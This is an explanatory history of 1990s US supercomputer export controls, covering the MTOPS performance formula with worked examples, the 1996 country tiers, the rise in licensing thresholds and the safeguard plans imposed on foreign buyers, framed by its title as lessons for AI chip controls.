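# US supercomputer export controls in the 1990s: performance thresholds, safeguard plans and their lessons for AI computing

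## Why the United States controlled supercomputer exports

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day at scientific calculation. From the mid-1980s, American companies needed their government's permission to sell supercomputers to many foreign buyers, some of whom had to accept limits on what they ran and who could log in. US officials feared above all that a foreign laboratory would use the machines to improve nuclear weapons. Regulators later preferred the name high-performance computer (HPC), and from the early 1990s they classified machines by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The policy has drawn fresh interest since the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022, because officials controlled who could buy the computers and also tried to govern how some sensitive ones were used abroad.

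### Licences, agencies and CoCom

A computer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a warhead. Export officials call products with both civilian and military uses dual-use goods, and since the 1940s US law has allowed the government to require a licence to export them. In the 1990s, computer companies applied for these licences to the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), part of the Department of Commerce. On sensitive cases, Commerce consulted the Departments of Defense and State, and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, also lists the intelligence agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Commerce was responsible for promoting exports and Defense was not, so Commerce might worry about losing a sale when Defense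 saw a security risk in the same application.

In *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, Wallerstein and Snyder trace the system to the Export Control Act of 1949. The act gave the executive branch broad authority to decide what needed a licence and largely exempted its decisions from public comment and judicial review, so exporters who objected could do little except lobby. Twenty years later, Congress asked officials to weigh trade as well as security. It also recommended that they consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product from a supplier outside US control. The Reagan administration then gave the Defense Department more influence over licensing.

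A licence requirement achieves little if an ally's companies will sell the same thing. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris and kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Their reasons were military. By the early 1950s the NATO governments had given up on matching the Soviet bloc's troop numbers and chosen to rely on better weapons. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that an alliance that depends on better technology also has to stop the other side from acquiring that technology.

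Any CoCom member could block another's sale, but the committee had no treaty basis. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, point out that of its 17 members only the United States controlled the resale of exported goods. They describe persistent smuggling, including a 1983 diversion of VAX computers that helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for Commerce and Defense, found few cases in which an adversary had covertly obtained and used a Western high-performance machine. The two accounts are compatible because the VAX was a minicomputer. Goodman and colleagues rate one model, the VAX-11/780, at 0.8 MTOPS, against 958 for the Cray supercomputer that engineers used to design the F-22 fighter. Smugglers seem to have moved mostly mid-range computers, and the largest machines generally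 stayed where their makers had installed them.

### What the machines did for weapons, codes and submarines

Weapon designers use computers to calculate how a nuclear explosion would develop without setting one off. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reserved its fastest machine, a Cray X-MP, for nuclear weapon design and analysis, according to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 25*, a blog history of a television programme about computing.

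A state can build a nuclear bomb without a supercomputer. The designers of the first American weapons used mechanical calculators, and Goodman and colleagues write that the belief that bomb design takes enormous computing power "is not and never was true". Supercomputers are most useful to a state that has already tested weapons, because simulations depend on measurements, many of them from test explosions. Such a state can use simulations to refine its warheads and keep some confidence in its stockpile while testing less. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, add that fewer tests also make progress easier to conceal. Export controls could therefore slow Russia or China in improving their existing weapons, but could do much less to stop a state without nuclear weapons from building a crude first one.

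Code-breaking was one of the two traditional grounds for the controls. The most direct way to break an enciphered message is to try every possible key until one produces readable text, and speed matters because an answer that arrives too late may be worthless. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a code-breaker who must find a key within 24 hours. But an agency can divide the keys among many small computers, since none of them needs results from the others. For that reason, the Stanford group concluded in 1995 that code-breaking could no longer justify the controls.

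Submarine design and detection still gave the United States a strong case for controlling supercomputer exports in 1995, although the public debate paid more attention to nuclear weapons. Navies find submarines largely by listening, and a detection system has to pick out a faint mechanical noise from everything else in the sea within minutes or seconds. To build a good one, engineers must first model how sound travels through water of a given depth and over a given sea bottom. Submarine designers need related calculations of how noise escapes through the hull. Goodman and colleagues looked at one US submarine project in which a single run took 10 to 20 hours on a top-end Cray and the engineers needed at least 2,000 runs, or between two and five years of one machine's time. That work did not divide well among smaller computers.

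### Few, heavy and dependent on the maker

Governments wanted to control supercomputers because of their military value, and the machines' physical character made control possible for a time. Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and for several years the United States was practically the only source. Control Data was the other large American maker. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC of Japan entered the market in the early 1980s. FCCSET, a US government panel on science and technology, complained that American makers had to buy fast chips from Japanese firms that were also their strongest competitors. Production runs were small in both countries, and a machine cost tens of millions of dollars.

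The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) calls goods of this kind "high-walls" products. Manufacturers make them by the tens or hundreds, with serial numbers, and they are often too large to move unnoticed. The subpanel put commodities, such as the ordinary personal computer, at the other extreme. These typically sold by the million, cost less than $25,000 and took up less than a cubic metre. The subpanel thought they were impossible to control and advised the government not to try.

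Each trait of the supercomputer made some form of cheating harder. The larger machines needed liquid cooling and special power supplies, so a buyer could not easily move one to a weapons laboratory in secret. The manufacturer sold directly to the customer and knew which building the computer was in. There were also few enough machines to keep records of them all; companies told Goodman and colleagues that they would begin to lose track somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand. Most importantly, the buyer could not run the machine for long without the manufacturer's help. The manufacturer's engineers trained the operators, repaired faults and installed upgrades, often over the machine's whole life. While on site they could see what was going on, and the industry relied on them as its "eyes and ears".

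This last point made it conceivable to control use after the sale. A licensing officer can refuse a suspicious buyer, but the National Academies subpanel also worried about "diversion-in-place", in which a legitimate buyer, such as a weather centre, lets the military run its programs on the installed computer. However, supercomputers kept internal records of who had used them, which an inspector or visiting engineer could read. The supplier could also threaten to withdraw maintenance. The subpanel thought this threat substantial in the Soviet Union, where no local industry could take over the servicing.

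The same subpanel expected controls on use to work best against a buyer who moved the machine elsewhere. It thought their effectiveness against other kinds of misuse would depend largely on local conditions, and it advised against relying on them where violations would be hard to detect. Military work inside a weather centre could well be hard to detect.

During the Cold War, these methods required little trust in the opposing government. According to *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian specialists, CoCom's members assumed Soviet agencies would try to divert technology and relied very little on their cooperation. The paper also notes that a machine with custom components is hard to copy because only a few suppliers have them. By contrast, manufacturers produced popular standard microprocessors in runs of 100,000 or more, and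 a suitcase could hold hundreds.

### The 1984 arrangement with Japan

Once Japanese firms could build supercomputers, an American refusal might simply hand them the sale. CoCom offered only a partial answer, since it dealt with communist countries and left out India, for example. US officials therefore opened talks with Tokyo, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports to third countries. The safeguard system began here. Certain buyers could have a machine if they accepted security conditions, such as restricted access and a record of use. (Johnston calls the whole scheme the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, a name easily confused with the safeguard plan that an individual buyer signed.)

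The arrangement was informal for its first seven years, and the United States published no regulations. The two governments worked from a list that named the ten or so fastest computers, and added new models that passed a certain speed. A working group under the Commerce Department settled the conditions of each sale with the manufacturer, which was practical because there were few manufacturers and few sales. The companies disliked the arrangement because unpublished rules made decisions look arbitrary, and because they suspected that Japan was holding its own manufacturers to a looser standard. Johnston judges that the system was effective until the mid- to late 1980s, when buyers began to find other ways to get supercomputer speeds.

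The United States and Japan renegotiated between March and June 1991. They replaced the list of names with a single speed threshold, gave each other 30 days to review licence applications, and eased the requirements for sales to Western allies. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) gave the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles as the reason for concern. Every sale to a country that posed a security or proliferation risk, such as one outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would require strict safeguards and prior consultation between the two governments. They also hoped to bring in the European countries where new suppliers were emerging.

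### From the Soviet bloc to proliferation

Fitzwater's statement did not mention the Soviet Union. Concern about other countries had become central by then, though it predated 1991, since the arrangement with Japan had covered non-communist buyers from the start. In 1989 Senator John Glenn warned that a state could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a device. The following year the George H. W. Bush administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required exporters to apply for a licence whenever Commerce told them that the buyer might use the goods in a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War made the change more urgent.

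Computer export controls were rather poorly suited to their new purpose. Goodman and colleagues thought that they would not fundamentally affect whether a non-nuclear state got the bomb, though they might delay a second generation of weapons. International controls also became weaker. CoCom dissolved in 1994 because its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has no veto, so a member may sell what another member has just refused to sell, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain.

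### Trade promoters and nonproliferation advocates

Johnston sorts the people who fought over these rules into two camps. The first, trade promoters, included computer makers, business associations, much of the Commerce Department and members of Congress from states with many computer firms. They wanted higher thresholds, quicker licences and fewer chances for other departments to delay them. They also wanted officials to count what foreign firms would soon be able to sell, because by the time anyone could prove foreign availability, the American company had lost the customer. Delay was harmful because computer products dated quickly. A Sun Microsystems witness told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of only 18 months. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated the losses from the remaining controls at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs.

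Nonproliferation advocates included Glenn, officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. They wanted the government, not the seller, to judge who a sensitive buyer really was and to check on the machine after delivery. When industry argued that someone else would make the sale, they replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, whatever its competitors do. They also argued that other countries may eventually adopt restrictions that one country first imposes alone. After a 1978 US law, for example, Washington required international safeguards for all its nuclear exports, and the European and Russian suppliers took 12 years to follow.

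Much of the dispute was about foreign availability, which depended on the size of the machine. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* argues that Japan was the only other serious producer and had controls as strict as America's. That argument was hard to rebut for the largest computers but much weaker for workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. By 1993 Sun was complaining of workstation competition from firms in Taiwan and South Korea, which had never belonged to CoCom. The paper also argues that Commerce was denying less than 2 percent of high-technology applications, but that figure leaves out delays and sales for which no one applied. The agencies were not as neatly divided as the two labels suggest. In a memo that the Wisconsin Project quotes, the State Department was prepared to consider ending the accord with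 Japan if Tokyo would not accept a higher threshold.

The United States and Japan made their arrangement on supercomputer exports in 1984 and renegotiated it in 1991, with a threshold of 195 MTOPS. In 1994 CoCom ended and the threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS. In 1996 the Commerce Department divided countries into four tiers, with Russia, China, India and Pakistan in the third. After disputed sales to Russia and China, Congress tightened the rules for that tier in 1997 by requiring advance notice of exports and inspections after delivery. The thresholds still kept rising, and the one for Tier 3 reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. The Wassenaar members adopted a new measure of computer speed in December 2005, and the United States stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

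## How computers were rated in MTOPS and how the thresholds rose

The 1991 speed threshold required a measure that would work for any computer design, including future ones. Export officials had long used the Processing Data Rate, which NIST, the US standards agency, described as essentially the rate at which a computer processes bits. Its definitions had been evolving for 15 to 20 years, and parts of them were still hard to interpret. Official definitions of a supercomputer from 1988 and 1990 used MFLOPS, or millions of floating-point operations per second. MFLOPS measure only floating-point arithmetic, the kind scientists use for very large and very small numbers.

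### From processor speed to a rating

The new measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), a formula that gives a whole computer one rating in MTOPS. The rating is theoretical because exporters calculated it from execution times certified by the manufacturer, without running a test program. The full method is in a technical note at the end of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US list of controlled goods. In the 2001 edition, the method had three steps.

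The exporter started with each computing element, the part of a processor that does arithmetic, and found its rate R in millions of operations per second. R was 1/t, where t was the time in microseconds for one floating-point addition or multiplication, whichever was faster. For an element that handled only whole numbers, R was 1/(3t), where t was the time for one addition. If an element finished several identical operations in one cycle of the processor's clock, t was the cycle time divided by the number of operations.

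Next came an adjustment for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the element works on. Longer words allow more precise calculation. The exporter multiplied R by a factor L to get the element's theoretical performance (TP):

L = 1/3 + WL/96, and TP = R × L

A 64-bit element had a factor of 1, a 32-bit element 2/3 and a 16-bit element 1/2. If an element could handle several word lengths, the exporter used the one that gave the highest result.

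Finally, the exporter added the elements together, starting with the fastest and discounting all the others:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The discount C depends on how closely the elements are connected. If they share one memory, C is 0.75 for every element after the first. If they have separate memories, C is 0.75 for the second to 32nd elements, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th and 0.30 after that. With separate memories, C also falls in proportion when the data links to an element carry less than 20 megabytes per second. This reduction does not apply to the second to twelfth elements if each is rated above 50 MTOPS.

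Take a machine with sixteen 64-bit processors that share a memory. Suppose that each has one computing element, runs at 200 megahertz and completes one floating-point operation per cycle. An operation then takes 0.005 microseconds, so R is 200. The word-length factor is 1, so TP is also 200. The first processor counts in full and the other fifteen count for 150 each:

CTP = 200 + 15 × 0.75 × 200 = 2,450 MTOPS

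The same processors can produce very different ratings in other arrangements, especially when there are many of them.

| How the 200-MTOPS processors are connected | Rating with 16 | Rating with 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 2,450 | 38,450 |
| Separate memories, links of 20 megabytes per second or more | 2,450 | 25,970 |
| Separate memories, links of 10 megabytes per second | 2,150 | 13,910 |
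| Ordinary local network | 200 each | 200 each |

Exporters did not add up the ratings of computers on a local network, or of computers joined by any connection that relied on software. A customer could therefore order 256 workstations and a network, and each workstation would be rated separately. Regulators did control exports of equipment specially designed to link computers above a certain speed, but they raised that threshold from 80 megabytes per second in 1996 to 1,250 by 2001.

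Small details of a chip's design also affected the rating. An element that could add and multiply in the same cycle counted as two elements. If the sixteen processors in the example could do that, the machine would rate 4,850 MTOPS instead of 2,450, although few programs would run twice as fast. Exporters had to assume that elements worked simultaneously if the manufacturer had claimed they did in a manual or brochure.

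The formula doesn't measure how quickly memory can supply the processors with data, which skewed comparisons between kinds of machine. It arguably understated the performance of traditional vector supercomputers, which apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers, relative to large groups of ordinary processors. That assessment comes from *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule in which BXA's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, retired MTOPS. The bureau also conceded that CTP could overstate the scientific ability of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, because those chips had gained instructions for sound and video that process many short numbers at once. A 200-megahertz element that adds sixteen 8-bit numbers per cycle rates 444 MTOPS, yet it may be no better at 64-bit physics calculations than the 200-MTOPS element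 in the example.

### The four tiers of 1996

For most of the early 1990s, the regulations had a single definition of a supercomputer. In January 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) dropped the term and made the threshold depend on the buyer's country. Its rule, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), carried out a reform that President Clinton had announced the previous October and sorted every country into one of four computer tiers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the tiers were based on whether a country followed international nonproliferation agreements, its relations with the United States, and how likely a computer sold there was to be passed on to someone else.

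| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia; South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and others | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Vietnam, most of the Middle East and North Africa, the rest of Eastern Europe | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for everyone |
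| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | From 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria; for almost any computer elsewhere |

A rating of 6 MTOPS is roughly that of an Intel 386, a 1985 personal computer processor, so Tier 4 was close to a complete embargo. Tier 3 was much more mixed, with Israel and the three Baltic states under the same thresholds as Russia and China. BXA also mistakenly listed Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

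The thresholds also applied to some computers built abroad. A foreign company that used controlled American chips to build a computer of more than 7,000 MTOPS needed US approval to sell it to a Tier 3 country, however small the American share of the parts. Exporters also could not ship a computer below the limit without a licence and then send upgrades that they knew would take it over the limit.

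### How exporters judged buyers in Tier 3

In Tier 3, any sale above 7,000 MTOPS needed an individual licence, whoever the buyer was, and officials expected to approve most civilian applications. At or below 2,000 MTOPS, the computer rules required no individual licence for any buyer.

Between the two thresholds, whether an export needed a licence depended on the buyer. Companies needed one to export to a military organisation or to one involved in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. Officials would decide these cases individually, considering the buyer's activities, its government's part in weapons proliferation and whether the machine would have one purpose or many. Companies could export to any other buyer under a general licence, a standing permission that required no application. For example, the Bureau of Export Administration said a company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS graphics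 workstation to a civilian customer in India this way. The bureau renamed these permissions "licence exceptions" later in 1996.

The exporter therefore decided what kind of buyer it had, and no official reviewed the decision before the computer left. BXA prohibited sales under the general licence to "known" military or weapons-related users. That standard was easy to apply to a laboratory whose name mentioned a missile programme, but much harder to apply to a university with a defence contract or a trading company that would not identify its customer. The government might have intelligence about such a buyer that the exporter lacked, but it had no occasion to use it if the exporter never applied for a licence. Congress partly closed this gap in 1997 by requiring advance notice of such sales.

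The sixteen-processor machine in the example, rated at 2,450 MTOPS, falls into this range. A company could decide for itself to sell it to a Chinese weather bureau but needed a licence to sell it to a Chinese missile institute. With thirteen processors, the machine would have been rated at exactly 2,000 MTOPS, and neither sale would have needed a licence under the computer rules.

In exchange for this freedom, companies had to record the date, end user, intermediaries, rating, quantity, value and end use for each export of computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more. BXA could ask to see these records and planned to require summaries every six months. One aim of the reform was to track sales around the world to learn how foreign militaries might be using fast computers.

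### The thresholds from 1991 to 2002

The figures below are the ratings above which exporters needed an individual licence to supply the buyers that most concerned the US government. From 1996, the figures are those for Tier 3 countries.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military and weapons-related buyers (MTOPS) | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 | A common speed threshold with Japan, to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles |
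| 1993–94 | 1,500 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Computers up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from February 2000 | Ordinary processors sold in numbers too large to control |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | Availability from suppliers outside the United States |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Separate military threshold ended | Availability from suppliers outside the United States |
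| January 2001 | 85,000 | No separate threshold | Wide availability, including linked personal computers |
| January 2002, in force in March | 190,000 | No separate threshold | Wide availability |

Sources disagree about some of the early entries. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the 195-MTOPS definition to 1992, probably because they are describing the Commerce Department's rule rather than the earlier agreement with Japan. For the next change, some accounts give 2,000 MTOPS and others 1,500. In 1993 the United States decided on its own to raise the threshold in the agreement to 2,000. Japan protested and would accept only 1,500, which the American definition used from 1994.

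The separate military threshold ended in 2000, but the 2001 rules still required exporters to get a licence to supply nuclear, chemical, biological or missile weapons projects, as well as some military buyers.

The Tier 2 threshold also rose, from 10,000 MTOPS to 20,000 in July 1999 and then, after an intermediate step, to 45,000 in August 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the intermediate level as both 30,000 and 33,000. The second is more likely, since they describe the August change as a rise from 33,000. In January 2001 Clinton eliminated Tier 2 by moving its remaining countries into Tier 1, on the grounds that they posed no security or proliferation threat.

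Computers entered the control list at a lower performance level than the ceiling for sales without an individual licence. A machine between the two levels could go to a permitted Tier 3 buyer under a licence exception with conditions. For instance, the buyer could not resell the computer without permission or let Iranian or North Korean nationals use it. Below the lower level, those conditions generally did not apply.

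The entry level was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000, and by 2001 it was 6,500. A notice in the Federal Register (2002) raised it to 28,000 in March 2002, the same week that the ceiling rose to 190,000. (McLoughlin and Fergusson give 12,000 for the entry level, but the text of the rule has 28,000.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the last step, in December 2003, when the entry level also reached 190,000. From then on, a computer rated below that figure could go to any country not under embargo or sanctions, usually without a licence or an exception.

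### The reasons officials gave

By 1996, officials had concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be on open sale around the world within two years, because manufacturers were putting several fast microprocessors into one workstation and software was getting better at dividing up difficult problems. They had also concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. They set the civilian threshold for Tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of what they expected to be widely available and below the level where they saw serious military value. This reasoning was coherent as long as the performance of widely available computers stayed below that level.

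In July 1999, the new civilian threshold of 12,300 MTOPS was above the level at which BXA had found many strategic uses three years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III processor could already reach about 1,300 MTOPS, and that Intel expected to sell chips of more than 5,000 MTOPS the following year. John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, cited "the practical impossibility of controlling" microprocessors that sold in the hundreds of thousands every month. He wanted to base the thresholds on that fact rather than on ad hoc judgements.

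John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that the Defense Department had refused to let the thresholds rise automatically and had insisted on keeping a lower one for military buyers. The separate military threshold ended the following year. Increases never became automatic, but the administration promised to review the thresholds every six months, and it announced four increases between July 1999 and January 2001.

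Politicians of both parties supported the 1999 change. It came just over a month after a House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, alleged that China had exploited the 1996 rules to advance its nuclear weapons programme. The administration had delayed the change for months to avoid partisan attacks. But Cox and George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, were among the Republicans who spoke of the need to help the computer industry.

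According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, officials justified the increases after 1998 by foreign availability. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) introduced a new argument, justifying the jump from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS by the wide availability of computing power, including what buyers could get by "clustering numerous lower level personal computers together". The MTOPS formula did not add up the performance of computers on an ordinary network, but officials were now raising the threshold because of what such networks could do. Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on high-performance computers altogether because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the 1997 law required it.

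In its notice in the Federal Register (2002), the Bush administration justified the 190,000 MTOPS threshold by citing "the widespread availability of computers" and repeated the previous year's language about American competitiveness. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, press reports at the time linked the change to Intel's Itanium processor, which rated 6,500 MTOPS, and to a popular server that used 32 of them and rated 190,000. If those reports were right, the government set the threshold at the rating of a particular product that American companies wanted to sell. Auditors took up the separate dispute over whether any of these levels also made sense for security.

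### Growth compared with single processors

From the middle of 1991 to March 2002, the threshold rose about 970-fold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling every 13 months on average. The rise was uneven. The civilian threshold for Tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 until July 1999, then rose 27-fold in 32 months.

The ratings of single processors rose more slowly than the threshold. The Intel 386 of 1985 rated about 6 MTOPS, the Pentium III of 1999 about 1,300 and the Itanium 6,500 at the start of 2002. From the 386 to the Itanium, ratings grew by about 50 percent a year, doubling roughly every 19 or 20 months. This slightly overstates the growth, because the Itanium was a server chip and the 386 went into desktops. At 50 percent a year, a processor's rating would have grown about 80-fold while the threshold grew 970-fold.

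Faster chips therefore account for only part of the rise. The remaining factor of about twelve came from allowing more processors in a machine before its seller needed a licence. In July 1999 the civilian threshold allowed a computer with between nine and twelve Pentium III chips, depending on how many computing elements the exporter counted in each. By 2002 it allowed 32 Itaniums. Over that period the threshold rose fifteenfold, because the rating of a leading chip rose about fivefold and the permitted number of chips about threefold.

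The formula helped large machines reach high ratings because exporters applied its discount for shared memory to individual elements rather than whole chips. If each Itanium had been a single element, the 32-processor server would have rated about 158,000 MTOPS. If each chip instead had four equal elements of 2,000 MTOPS, one chip would rate 6,500, because three of its four elements would already be discounted, and 32 chips would rate 192,500, close to the reported figure. Adding a chip to a large machine thus raised its rating by nearly as much as the chip rated alone.

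Ordinary computers still soon came within range of the thresholds. The Pentium III desktop of 1999 came close to the 1,500 MTOPS that had defined a supercomputer five years earlier. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson write, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, a shop in Moscow or Shanghai would have needed an American licence to import many of them.

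The rules show what officials allowed and the reasons they were willing to publish. For sales within the thresholds, the main evidence about the buyer was in the exporter's files, which recorded the name and purpose the buyer had declared by the day of shipment. Those files would not show whether a university lent its computer to a missile designer a year later.

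## What safeguard plans required of buyers

An exporter's records ended on the day of shipment. For sales that needed an individual licence, US officials tried to control how the computer was used in the years afterwards through a safeguard plan, in which the buyer accepted limits on what it could run and who could use it. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) listed 36 possible conditions for these plans in the January 1996 rule that created the four tiers.

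After Commerce and the other agencies had reviewed a licence application, BXA told the exporter which conditions from this list it wanted. The exporter then had to submit a plan signed by the buyer and certified by the buyer's government. The full list therefore shows the most BXA might ask for, and a buyer might have accepted only a few of the conditions. Outsiders can rarely find out which, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the chapter on licence applications in today's regulations, keeps information from applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves its release.

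Before 1996 the safeguards were in section 776.11 of the regulations, which covered only supercomputers. *Computers* (1994), the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) notice that raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS, said the bureau would rewrite the safeguards for certain countries after finishing its talks with Japan. In January 1996 BXA deleted section 776.11 and put the 36 conditions in section 776.10, which covered computers generally. It did not explain how they differed from the old ones. It may have reused older text, because the condition on university review groups refers readers to condition 28 for a committee that appears in condition 30.

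### Approved uses and excluded users

The buyer promised to use the computer only for the work named on the licence. It needed BXA's written permission to change the uses or users, resell the machine or transfer it to another owner in the same country. The exporter could send only software that supported the approved uses, and no technology for developing or manufacturing the computer. It also had to have someone attend or monitor the shipment to prevent theft, and could not use carriers or facilities in a Tier 4 country.

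Nationals of Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could not touch the computer or log in to it without BXA's written consent. Nobody could give them a password or run work on their behalf, and the buyer could not knowingly connect to a network they operated. A university with an Iranian doctoral student therefore had to keep that student off the machine, even if the research was on the approved list.

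### Guards and the maker's staff

The buyer had to keep the computer in one secure building and post security personnel there. Besides guarding the building, they decided who could use the computer, opened accounts, issued passwords and took random samples of users' data. They read the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year. They could also inspect any program, stop a job while it was running and examine its output. Doing all of this well would have required the skills of a good systems programmer.

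These guards worked for the buyer or its government. To offset this, BXA could require the exporter to station its own representatives at the site or keep them readily available. The representatives guided the guards and were present when the guards opened accounts, sampled data or generated logs. Only the representatives could change the password system or see the operating system's source code. The exporter also did all the maintenance, and its representatives controlled a deliberately small stock of spare parts. The licence thereby required the same dependence on the manufacturer that had made supercomputers controllable in the first place.

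Safeguard plans required a steering committee of local nationals to oversee the centre and a security staff, chosen by the buyer or its government, to audit the safeguards every year. A technical committee that included at least one employee of the exporter had to approve every account. A university, or any other buyer that used the machine for several purposes, also needed a peer review group with experts from each department that used it. For some sales, BXA could require the exporter to supply staff to help run the centre for a set period.

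The maker's representatives were the main outsiders in daily contact with the computer, and they worked for a company that hoped to sell the buyer more equipment. Together with the guards, they had to report every month on how people had used the machine and how the safeguards were working. BXA estimated that each monthly report would take 30 minutes to prepare and each log would take five. It seems to have expected brief reports, though agencies tend to underestimate how long paperwork takes.

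### Passwords, terminals and the two modes of work

The guards had to change passwords often and unpredictably, and users who misused a password lost their access. The buyer needed BXA's permission to connect the machine to computers outside the centre and, generally, to place terminals outside the building. An authorised remote terminal had to be as physically secure as the centre and use a dedicated line. It received a minimal share of processor time and memory, and a guard had to confirm the user's identity before each session. Data from outside the centre went to a separate processor, where staff could examine it before it reached the main computer.

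The most elaborate condition divided all work into "development" and "production". In development mode, users could write, edit and test programs once someone had verified that their project matched the approved use. The guards set limits on the computing resources available in this mode, with the maker's representatives present. In production mode, users had the full power of the machine but could not alter a program or use any tool that might alter one. Before a program could move from development to production, the guards and the maker's representatives both had to certify that it served an approved use. Any later change needed new approval.

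This separation made it harder for a user to get a harmless program approved and then turn it into a forbidden one, because users could edit programs only in the mode with limited computing power.

The operating system also recorded enough data on each production job to produce a statistical profile of how the program ran. BXA did not define the measurements, which presumably included processor time and memory use. A profile could show that a program with the same name was behaving differently from the week before, but could not by itself show what the program was calculating.

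The licence could also set a monthly limit on processor time, which the buyer could not let users exceed without BXA's written consent. This condition was easier to enforce than most because it only required checking recorded usage, without judging anyone's purpose. It also suited the threat, since work on the scale of the American submarine project that Goodman and colleagues examined would be difficult to fit within an allowance meant for a university's ordinary research.

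### Checks by outsiders

BXA could require a separate electronic link for the maker to audit all work on the machine remotely, in addition to or instead of on-site staff. The maker could use this link to inspect jobs in progress and collect the profiles, the logs from both modes and the records of security incidents.

An independent consultant had to audit the computer's use and the safeguards every quarter. The US government and the buyer's government both had to approve the consultant, and the buyer paid. At least once a year, the buyer had to admit US officials or company staff on short notice and show them anything relevant to the computer's use. These inspectors could read programs and their input and output, and check the list of users against the licence. Logs had to show who had used the machine, when and for how long, and a second set of records gave the name and purpose of each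 project.

However, an inspector could examine only the files on the computer that day and the samples that staff had stored earlier. How much an annual visit could reveal therefore depended on the sampling during the rest of the year.

### A weather forecast under the strictest plan

Suppose a university in a Tier 3 country buys a 9,000-MTOPS computer in 1996, and BXA imposes every condition on the list. A meteorologist there wants to forecast the monsoon with a three-hour run each night.

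She first describes the project to the peer review group, which decides whether she and the work are acceptable and sets limits on the work, such as 90 hours of machine time a month. If her request would exceed the monthly processor time on the licence, the university has to write to BXA in Washington and wait for a reply. Otherwise the group sends its recommendation to the security staff and the technical committee, and the committee approves her account. Her Syrian research assistant cannot have an account without BXA's permission, and she may not run anything for him.

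A guard opens the user's account and issues a password while the manufacturer's representative watches. For several weeks the user writes and tests her program in development mode, where the guards may inspect it at any time. The guards and the representative then examine the finished program and certify that it matches her description. After that, the system protects it against changes.

Each night, measurements from weather stations around the country go through the separate processor before they reach the main computer. The forecast program runs in production mode, and the operating system records its behaviour. If the forecaster notices in the morning that the program handles clouds badly, the guards have to approve her correction under the representative's supervision before the next run. With a daily deadline, she would probably find this exasperating.

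The guards read the log the next day, and the maker's engineers can check the computer over their electronic link at any time. At the end of each month, the peer review group reports any run that exceeded its limits. The consultant visits every three months. An inspector who comes once a year can compare the certified program with the stored data samples and ask, for example, why a forecast that normally takes three hours took nine one night.

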